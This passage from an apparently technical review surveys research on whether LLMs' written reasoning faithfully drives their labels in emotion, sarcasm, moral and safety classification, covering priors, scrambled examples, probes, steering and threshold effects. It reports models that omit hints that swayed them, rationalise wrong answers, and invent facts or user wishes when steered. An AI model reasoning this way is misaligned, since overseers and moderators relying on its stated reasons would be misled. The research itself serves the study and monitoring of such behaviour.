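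Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues measured this limit on two collections of social media posts in which a post can express several emotions or none. They estimated each model's prior by giving it examples with random labels, since its predictions then can't reflect any real link between the example texts and their labels. They then gave the model correctly labelled examples and compared its new predictions with the prior and with the reference labels:

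pull of the prior = similarity to the prior − similarity to the reference labels

One of their similarity measures is the Jaccard score, the number of labels two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a model labels a post "anger" and "sadness", its prior is "anger" alone, and the reference labels are "sadness" and "fear". The similarity is 1/2 to the prior and 1/3 to the reference, so the pull is 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17.

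The pull was usually positive and grew with model size. GPT-3.5 did no better with correct examples than with randomly labelled ones. A much smaller classifier trained on the task outperformed all the language models, so the reference labels followed a learnable pattern. When the researchers put GPT-3.5's own prior predictions in the examples and scored it against those predictions, its score almost doubled. GPT-3.5 could therefore apply a labelling scheme fairly consistently if the scheme was already close to its own.

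### Scrambled reasoning in emotion and moral labels

A bare label doesn't explain why a text belongs in a category, so expert reasoning in the examples might overcome a prior that labels alone can't. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* with six models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and GPT families. They used 100 posts labelled with seven groups of emotions and 100 texts labelled with six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Again, a text could have several labels.

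Two experts independently wrote reasoning for the examples. The main experiments used one expert's reasoning, and the other's served as a check. Prompts with reasoning contained 5 or 15 examples, while plain few-shot prompts contained 5, 25 or 45. The researchers ran each experiment three times with different examples or labels.

To expose the prior, they broke the links between each example's text *x*, label *y* and reasoning *z*.

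| Examples | How they were drawn | What still matches |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | p(x, y, z) | Everything |
| Random reasoning | p(x, y) × p(z) | Text and label |
| Random labels | p(x, z) × p(y) | Text and reasoning |
| Fully scrambled | p(x) × p(y) × p(z) | Nothing |

In the fully scrambled version, an example might read:

> My train is an hour late again. Fantastic service.
> Reasoning: The writer thanks a stranger for returning a lost wallet, which shows admiration. Label: fear

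In each example, the text, reasoning and label are typical of the task but unrelated to one another. After reading 15 of these, a model should label new posts badly if it learns how to judge emotions from its examples, but much as before if it only needs them to recognise the task.

The larger models came closer to the second pattern. Their predictions with proper examples resembled those with fully scrambled examples more than they resembled the reference labels. In the less capable models, random reasoning changed the predictions more, while random labels alone made little difference.

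Some resemblance to the prior is expected, because two runs of the same model share its misreadings. The check with the second expert makes the size of this resemblance easier to judge, because it shows how much predictions vary when both sets of reasoning are valid. In the less capable models, random reasoning changed the predictions more than switching experts did, so these models were using the content of the reasoning.

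Chain of thought also brought little improvement over plain examples. It brought none on moral foundations, where GPT-4o did notably better with five plain examples than with reasoning. On emotions, the best models barely improved, while the smallest improved a great deal. The smallest model may have had a weaker prior to overcome, or more room to improve. In the sarcasm benchmark described earlier, models with poor direct answers also gained the most.

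The scrambling affected only the examples. Each model still wrote its own reasoning about each new text, and that reasoning may have influenced the label. The experiment shows that the larger models learned little about labeling from the experts' reasoning.

### Sensible reasons after scrambled examples

The two experts also rated the models' output. They judged whether the reasoning was plausible and relevant to the text, and whether the labels followed directly from the reasoning, but not whether either was correct. The table gives the percentage of outputs that passed.

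| Model | Examples | Task | Reasoning reasonable | Labels follow from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Normal | Moral foundations | 99 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | Scrambled | Moral foundations | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | Normal | Emotions | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | Scrambled | Emotions | 89 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | Normal | Moral foundations | 92 | 91 |
| Llama 3 70B | Normal | Emotions | 90 | 98 |

On subjective tasks, the models agreed poorly with the reference labels, yet at least 90% of their reasoning was judged plausible when the examples were normal. This is the clearest sign for such tasks that reasoning can be plausible even when the label is wrong. Chochlakis and colleagues noticed that the models routinely missed sarcasm and other nuances while still giving valid, if rudimentary, reasons. Someone who checked only whether the reasoning made sense would have approved most of the mistakes.

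After reading about 15 scrambled examples, in which the arguments had nothing to do with their texts, GPT-4o still wrote reasonable arguments of its own in more than 80% of cases. This ability evidently didn't come from the experts' examples, so reasonable arguments don't show that a model has adopted the criteria those examples were meant to teach.

Scrambling did have an effect on moral foundations, where the share of labels that followed from the reasoning fell from 87% to 48%. GPT-4o may have copied the pattern in the prompt, where labels and reasoning were unrelated. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that larger models virtually disregard the evidence in the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 39 points. It is also unclear why the same scrambling left the emotion labels as coherent as before.

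The samples are small. If the experts rated 100 outputs per condition, which seems likely because the percentages are round, the fall from 95% to 89% on emotions could be chance, but the two falls on moral foundations are too large to be. The raters had also written the reasoning for the examples, so they may have favoured arguments that resembled their own. The list of models includes GPT-4o mini, but the ratings are reported for GPT-4o. Both names probably refer to the smaller model.

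All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. The 2026 results on empathy showed that newer models can still lack a dataset's conventions. But those tests included no examples, so they can't show whether a current model would learn the conventions from good reasoning in its prompt.

### Reasons before or after the label

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) moved the reasoning instead of scrambling it. They compared examples without explanations to examples that explained the label before giving it and examples that gave the label first and then explained it. When the label comes first, the model's own explanation can't affect it, so any difference from the plain examples must come from the explanations in the prompt.

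The task closest to content classification was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives percentage accuracy on 250 sentence pairs.

| Model | No explanations | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

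Explaining before answering made three of the four models worse, InstructGPT by 15 points, and improved only text-davinci-002, the most capable. On simple invented puzzles about who spends time with whom, that model scored 72.0% with plain examples, 81.1% when it answered before explaining and 86.9% when it explained before answering. So about 9 points of the 15-point gain came from reading explained examples, and the other 6 from writing the explanation before the answer. The explain-then-annotate tests described earlier also suggested that explained examples can help without the model reasoning first.

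Ye and Durrett also checked whether InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers. On the sentence pairs, 98.8% did, but only 62% of the labels were correct. On the puzzles, when the answer came first, 95.2% of the explanations supported it, but only 51.6% matched the statements in the puzzle.

A factual explanation was a much better sign of a correct answer than an explanation that merely supported the answer. On the same puzzles, either the explanation was factual and the answer correct, or both were wrong, 89.6% of the time. Ye and Durrett therefore had a program check the model's five most likely answers in turn and choose the first with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

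*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from newer models. It found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints, though such cases were rare. It recommends using written reasoning to flag unreliable outputs, not to certify correct ones. In content classification, a moderator can flag a label as unreliable when the reasoning misquotes the post or names a target that the post doesn't mention. A claim that the writer is bitter may be impossible to check against the post.

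### Cutting and corrupting the model's own reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning that a 175-billion-parameter chat model had written in response to questions from eight multiple-choice sets. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another they inserted a mistake, let the model continue its reasoning from there, and then asked for the answer.

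The scores in the table run from 0 to 1. Each is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
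| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra questions and hardly at all for easy science questions. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. A changed answer shows that the reasoning had an effect, which may be good or bad.

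Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain over answering directly, which matches what Wei and colleagues had found in maths. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the exact phrasing didn't contain hidden information. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suspected this was because larger models can more often reach the answer without reasoning.

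Later experiments found a problem with this kind of test. Reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, so damaging the ending may only change what the model copies. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had a small Qwen model read worked solutions to 300 maths problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia first deleted only the sentence that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

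Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. Larger models therefore seem less likely to copy an answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning, at least in maths.

The same problem would arise with the post about the mayor. The reasoning might end "so the thanks are probably mocking", which nearly states the label. If a researcher changed "mocking" to "sincere" and the label changed too, the model might have just copied the last word. To test whether the label depends on the argument, the researcher would have to delete the conclusion and alter the remark about long speeches.

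Newer work on maths examines tasks where the model does need its reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that erasing the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 points, while shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. When the researchers kept only the first part of the reasoning, accuracy rose in step with how often that part already stated the answer.

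Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.7% on competition maths with its reasoning intact, 89.7% with the lines shuffled and 0% with no reasoning. The abstract reports a loss of less than half a point from shuffling lines, but the three models lost between 2.5 and 9.6 points on programming problems.

These scores depend on making the model answer immediately. When Chen and colleagues removed the reasoning but let DeepSeek write freely, it worked out some of the problems again and scored 46.3%. A researcher who damages a model's reasoning about a post should likewise let it output only a label, because otherwise it may correct the reasoning without the researcher noticing.

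In maths, accuracy depends on the content of the reasoning, though often not on its order. Masking every digit in the reasoning reduced accuracy to zero, while masking every letter slightly improved it. Reasoning about sarcasm doesn't rely on numbers in this way, so the maths results are weak evidence about which parts of it a classifier might use. In the labelling benchmarks described earlier, large models usually gained or lost only a few points when they skipped the reasoning altogether, so they can label most posts from the post alone.

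### Reasoning shaped by the first answer

A model's initial leaning can affect both the reasoning it writes and how it uses that reasoning. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) call this confirmation bias, after the psychological term for seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense and social situations.

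They took the probabilities that a model assigned to the *n* answers without reasoning as a stand-in for its beliefs. They measured the strength of those beliefs by entropy, scaled so that 0 is certainty and 1 is complete indecision:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ p log p, summed over the n answers

For a choice between "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic", probabilities of 95% and 5% give an entropy of 0.29 bits, and 60% and 40% give 0.97 bits.

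When Mistral-7B was already confident in an answer before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, focused on that answer and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. It was also more likely to keep its initial answer, so its confident mistakes tended to go uncorrected. With reasoning, its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.0% on the commonsense quiz but rose from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems.

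These are correlations, and they could reflect question difficulty, since a strong belief often goes with an easy question, which needs less explanation. Difficulty is a weaker objection to a second experiment, in which Wan and colleagues gave one model (the reader) reasoning that another had written. They kept only questions on which the reasoning pointed clearly to an answer other than the reader's own first choice. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which the reader followed the reasoning.

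| Reader | Writer | Questions | Strong belief | Middling | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | Common sense | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Common sense | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | Social situations | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Social situations | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

Both models followed the reasoning less often when they had a strong prior against its conclusion. If the second call of a two-stage prompt still includes the post, a model with a strong prior towards "not sarcastic" may therefore choose that label despite a good argument for "sarcastic".

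However, a model is sometimes right to resist an argument. Wan and colleagues measured whether a model followed the reasoning, regardless of whether the reasoning was correct, so a confident model that rejected a bad argument would score as badly as one that stuck to a wrong answer. Distinguishing the two would require separate results for correct and incorrect arguments. The models were also small, and none of the tasks involved labeling content.

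### Unchanged labels and easy cases

The reasoning may have influenced the label even if the label stays the same when the reasoning is removed. If a post is easy to classify, its text and the reasoning may each be enough to settle the label, so removing one still leaves enough to produce the same label.

Suppose a model labels 100 posts. Reasoning changes none of its labels on the 80 easy posts and 8 of its labels on the 20 hard ones. Removing the reasoning then changes 8% of all labels but 40% of the labels on hard posts. Reporting only the first figure makes the reasoning look almost useless, though it may decide many of the cases where someone would want it. Sorting the posts by the model's confidence when it answers directly would show the difference.

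Garcia makes the same point about controls. If a model does as well from the question alone as it does with the reasoning, damaging the reasoning can't show which parts of it matter. For easy posts, inserting an argument for the opposite label would be more informative than deleting the reasoning. If the label flipped, that would show the model can use the reasoning, even though it doesn't need it.

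Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school logic and science. Ordinary chat models changed their answer in 25% of cases and reasoning models in 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger reasoning model's output, changed theirs in 65%. How much reasoning affects the answer therefore depends on the model's training as well as its size.

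Even when the answer doesn't change, the model may have considered alternatives and returned to its first choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked for the answer after every reasoning step and tracked the probability of the final answer. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, that probability sometimes moved noticeably even when the answer ended up the same. In chat models it mostly stayed flat, except on hard science questions. This suggests that on easier questions the reasoning mainly justified an answer the model already favoured.

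Reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful just because deleting it leaves the label unchanged. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be an accurate account of it. For example, a model might lean towards "sarcastic" because people rarely welcome three-hour speeches, and then give exactly that reason.

Reasoning can also influence an answer without being faithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to some prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In some distilled models, the reasoning steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran similar tests on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint, so it would count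 as unfaithful under the usual test.

They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the reasoning mattered in those cases even though it left the hint out. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of this reasoning was incomplete rather than false. When they sampled 16 answers per question from Gemma-3-4B instead of one, the professor came up at least once in close to 90% of cases. When the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags, sampling more answers made little difference.

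## Whether the label is settled before the reasoning is written

Tampering with the written reasoning shows whether the model's label depends on that text, but not whether the label was already settled before the model wrote any. To test that, researchers use probes and steering on the model's internal state just before the reasoning begins.

### Probes and steering

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. The small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 lists for the last token of a prompt, each with 2,048 numbers. Those lists can reflect the whole prompt, because the model uses all the earlier tokens when it computes the activations for each token.

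A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Suppose a model reasons about 1,000 posts and labels them, and a researcher stores the activations from just before each piece of reasoning began. Using half of the posts, the researcher weights each number so that the sum tends to be high when the model went on to answer "sarcastic" and low when it didn't. If the same weights predict the model's labels on the other half, the activations contained information about the label before the model wrote any reasoning. The probe predicts the label the model will give, whether or not that label is correct.

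The weights can come from simple averages:

w = average activations before "sarcastic" − average activations before "not sarcastic"

With two numbers instead of thousands, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 2), so their difference is w = (2, −1). Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, which here is the chance that a random post the model labelled "sarcastic" scores higher than a random post it labelled "not sarcastic". The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

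A probe can reach a high AUC by picking up something that accompanies the label but doesn't cause it. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but only because the problems came in different formats. Causal tests found no link between the pattern it detected and how the model reasoned. Being able to read the label at a given layer also doesn't show that the model decides there. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which covers models that compare two answers, editing the activations changed verdicts at earlier layers than the first one where a probe could read them.

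Steering tests for causation by adding a multiple of w to the activations *h* while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

In the example, adding w to the average "not sarcastic" activations, (1, 2), gives the average "sarcastic" activations, (3, 1). If adding w changes the label more often than adding a random vector of the same length, the direction of w affects the label.

### Yes/no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five chat models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes/no tasks. Each few-shot chain-of-thought prompt contained four examples with reasoning. The probe used the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step". The accuracy figures below are averages over the five models.

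| Task | Example | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without → with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Someone uses an iPhone at Iwo Jima | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4 → 79.6 |
| Social norms | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8 → 85.6 |
| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2 → 81.5 |
| Logic | The order of three books on a shelf | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6 → 78.2 |

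The probes did worst on the two tasks where reasoning improved accuracy most. On the logic problems, the models evidently worked out part of the answer as they wrote.

The social norms task is the closest to content classification. The models' answers differed from the reference labels for about 14% of the actions, yet the probes predicted those answers almost perfectly, so they must have picked up each model's own answer, including its mistakes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 2% of the answers they sampled on this task changed. An argument for the opposite answer changed 10% to 38% of them, so the early answers were stable but could still be changed.

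Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction. For every model and task, this reversed more answers than steering in random directions, and the gap was widest in the largest models. Strong steering in random directions also reversed about half the answers, as one would expect if it left the model guessing between two options.

The push applied to every token the model wrote, including the answer, so it may have changed the final choice directly without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the model writes its answer.

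### Tool calls in reasoning models

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather, or reply without one. Linear probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks.

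The next table gives the percentage of decisions that changed under the strongest steering, with 100 requests for each figure.

| Model | Benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, depending on model and benchmark. A direction taken from an unrelated true/false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction. But in half of the eight comparisons, most decisions did not change even under the strongest steering.

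The strongest steering also changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched on (26% to 62%) than with it off (18% to 29%). If the decision were already settled before the reasoning was written, switching the reasoning off should have made little difference. Steering may work partly through what the model writes, although a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

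Cox and colleagues had less success with GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model they tried. Early activations predicted its answers less well on every task except anachronisms, and steering barely changed its answers. They suspect reinforcement learning makes such models depend more on what they write. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering tests because its architecture needs a different technique. It routes each token through only some of the network, so the weak steering result may reflect the method rather than the model's reasoning.

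### What the steered models wrote

In tests by Cox and colleagues, many steered models wrote arguments for the answer they had been pushed towards. One, pushed towards "plausible" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Before steering, another model wrote that telling on people is inappropriate. After steering, it equated this with whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered that it is appropriate.

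Other models wrote true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then labeled as implausible the statement that limes are the cheapest. Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence that steering's effect on the answer doesn't always depend on the written argument.

GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 wrong answers that steering produced. It found 47 with a false premise that supported the conclusion, 40 with true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both faults. It marked the other 5 as sound. Reasoning with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the changed answers probably came from damage to the model's reasoning ability.

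The tool-calling models also gave made-up justifications. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally explained that it couldn't. When steered, it set the volume to 100 and treated that as what the user wanted.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other models sort the responses into types. The two agreed on 161 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes. In another 48, it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. Models steered away from a tool call more often hedged or wavered. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B questioned whether it needed the state's name, then asked the user for more information.

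These faults were easy to spot because the tasks had checkable facts. In a subjective task, a steered model might not need to write anything false. GPT-5-mini classified the comparison with whistleblowing as a false premise, but some readers would find it reasonable.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for what they call motivated reasoning, where a model switches to an answer because of a hint and then justifies it on other grounds. They gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra, each with and without a hint. They analysed only responses in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

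Before the models wrote anything, probes predicted which responses would switch to the hinted answer with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. That is well above chance but far less reliable than the best results on yes/no answers and tool calls, even though these probes were non-linear and therefore more flexible.

It is harder to tell whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have given it anyway. On this task, probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it. Probes applied after the reasoning did better, but GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might do as well as the probes. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't steer the models, so their results show that activations predict motivated reasoning but not that they cause it.

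The most effective hint presented an answer as one the model had given earlier and asked the model to explain it. A review stage that shows the model its first label does something similar. Models resisted hints most often on algebra questions and followed them much more often on common-sense questions. Labels that can't be calculated may be similarly easy to sway.

### Harder questions and revised answers

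An early leaning doesn't always last. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe on the model's activations, and a second model that read only the text so far. They measured how differently the two predictions improved as the reasoning continued. A score near 0 means they improved together, as they should if the text shows the answer taking shape.

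| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the probe could often read the answer from the activations long before the text revealed it. On the harder ones, the answer emerged in DeepSeek-R1's text and activations at almost the same pace. Even on the easier set, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish in only 215 of 522 responses.

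In one of the other cases, a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that was correct for Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38 the model identified that the question specified Python 3, and both the written answer and the probe's prediction changed. Reconsiderations and similar turns were about twice as common in responses where confidence was not consistently high, so they often reflected real uncertainty.

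Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes performed near chance, so they needed probes that combine activations from many tokens. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model is undecided.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked only at maths, logic and science problems where reasoning had clearly helped. They interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. The answer usually became fixed at a single sentence, after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Before that sentence, the models sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later dropped it. The reasoning decided these answers, but the models often kept checking their work afterwards, with little effect on the answer.

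Tool decisions sometimes changed too. In the study by Esakkiraja and colleagues, probe readings from before and after the reasoning differed in just under 20% of cases.

### Sentiment, toxicity and hate speech

Searches of preprints for work on sentiment, emotion, toxicity, hate speech and stance turned up no study that decoded such a label before a model reasoned about it. The searches weren't exhaustive, but the most relevant studies they found address different questions:

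- *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) predicts sentiment directly from activations, without any generated text, and doesn't test whether reasoning would change the prediction.
- Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, predicted whether a reasoning model's own reply would be harmful. Their best type of probe averaged an AUC of 0.925, but it used activations from the reasoning as well as the prompt.
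- Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, decoded which ethical theory each step of a moral judgement drew on, but not the judgement itself.
- *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) covers AI judges that compare two answers. Activations before the verdict predicted whether it would change if the answers swapped places, but the study didn't show that the judges used this information.

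The social norms task is therefore the best available evidence. It suggests that small chat models often settle simple labels before they reason, which would help explain why reasoning adds so little accuracy on many labelling tasks. But many of the task's items are short and clear-cut. Reasoning may affect the label more when a tweet's irony depends on context, as it did with the answers to the harder science questions.

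In the sarcasm benchmark described earlier, Qwen3-8B produced about 400 fewer false positives when it reasoned, so reasoning changed many of the labels it gave when answering directly. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports a similar effect in moral dilemmas, where models that reasoned before choosing were generally more inclined to save a group over an individual than models that chose first and explained afterwards.

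Neither result proves that the written reasoning changed the answer, because the instruction to reason could have shifted the model toward a different label before it wrote anything. A probe applied just before the reasoning could help identify the cause. If the probe already predicted the new label, the instruction would be the more likely cause, and if it still predicted the old label, the reasoning would be.

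## Effects on confidence, thresholds and annotator disagreement

A model that labels a post also gives the label a probability. A moderator can use the probability to decide which posts to remove automatically, and a researcher can use it to find posts that people are likely to disagree about. Written reasoning changes both the labels and the probabilities, and it can make the labels more accurate but the probabilities less useful.

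### From probabilities to flags

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To get the probability of a label, a researcher supplies the start of an answer, such as "Classification:", and reads the probabilities of the permitted labels at that point. They may not add up to exactly 1, since the model could also write something else, so the researcher rescales them:

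score = p("unsafe") / (p("unsafe") + p("safe"))

For example, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18 give a score of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. When the model answers directly, its answer y starts right after the post x, so the score comes from p(y|x). With a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning z before the answer, so the score comes from p(y|x, z) and depends on the particular reasoning it generated.

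The classifier flags a text if its score reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it picks the more probable label. Raising the threshold reduces the false positive rate, the share of acceptable texts that the classifier wrongly flags, but also lowers recall, because some unsafe texts no longer reach the threshold.

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 safe posts and 100 unsafe ones, with and without reasoning.

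| Threshold | Direct: unsafe posts caught | Direct: safe posts flagged | Reasoning: unsafe posts caught | Reasoning: safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 200 | 80 | 100 |
| High enough to flag only 10 safe posts | 40 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Reasoning does better on both measures at a threshold of 0.5, but much worse under the strict limit, because too many of the remaining false alarms score as high as clearly unsafe posts.

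The strict result depends only on the order of the scores. If reasoning pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept the order, the researcher could move the threshold and flag the same posts as before. Recall falls only if reasoning lifts some safe posts above unsafe posts that used to score higher.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues tested this at Apple on two tasks. In one, a model judged whether a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply was unsafe. In the other, it judged whether an answer made claims that its source documents didn't support. The safety task, which is closer to moderation, used nine test sets.

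The researchers compared labels with and without reasoning in five ordinary models and three reasoning models. They switched off reasoning in the reasoning models by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. They also trained a version of Llama-3-8B on the data used to train GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons before it labels. The table shows the trained Llama model's average results on the safety task, in per cent.

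| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6 | 76.9 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.7 | 19.8 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0 | 62.6 |

With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. On a platform with a million texts, 10,000 of them unsafe, it would correctly flag about 7,700 texts and raise about 151,000 false alarms. Limiting false alarms to 1% of the safe texts would cut them to 9,900, but the classifier would then catch about 1,400 unsafe texts with reasoning and 4,000 without.

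Reasoning lowered recall more consistently than it raised accuracy. Among the eight models without special training, it raised the smallest one's accuracy on the safety task by 11 points but changed the others' by only −2.3 to +2.5 points. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell in all eight, by 2 to 24 points.

Training seems to matter too. Before its extra training, Llama-3-8B caught 29.5% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 31.8% without, at the 1% limit. Training on examples with reasoning therefore created most of the gap between 13.8% and 40.0%. The three reasoning models, which other developers had trained to reason about other kinds of problems, had gaps of 18 to 24 points. The gap may be largest in models trained to reason toward a definite answer, although some ordinary models also lost more than 10 points.

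Reasoning helped more when the task was to check answers against documents. Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, was 83.0% accurate with reasoning and 71.9% without. Direct answers still had better recall at a 1% false positive rate (46.5% against 35.4%), but reasoning had slightly better recall at 5%. The best choice for this task therefore depends on how many false positives the user can accept.

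### How a safe text comes to look certainly unsafe

To see where the confident errors came from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". In one example, Llama-3-8B without the extra training assessed a safe request from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

This request would have been cleared easily if the model had answered directly, but with reasoning it would have been cleared only at a threshold above 0.99, which would miss many unsafe texts. This may be because each sentence the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If it mentions a possible harmful use early on, later sentences can build on that, and the model then bases its label on a one-sided argument.

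Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability of "unsafe" again rose steadily. Part of that rise comes from how the texts were selected, since a text that started low had to end above 50% to count as a false alarm. But the selection doesn't explain why the errors ended close to 100%, and this near-certainty makes a strict threshold fail. Without reasoning, the trained classifier gave many texts moderate scores, between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors were less confident.

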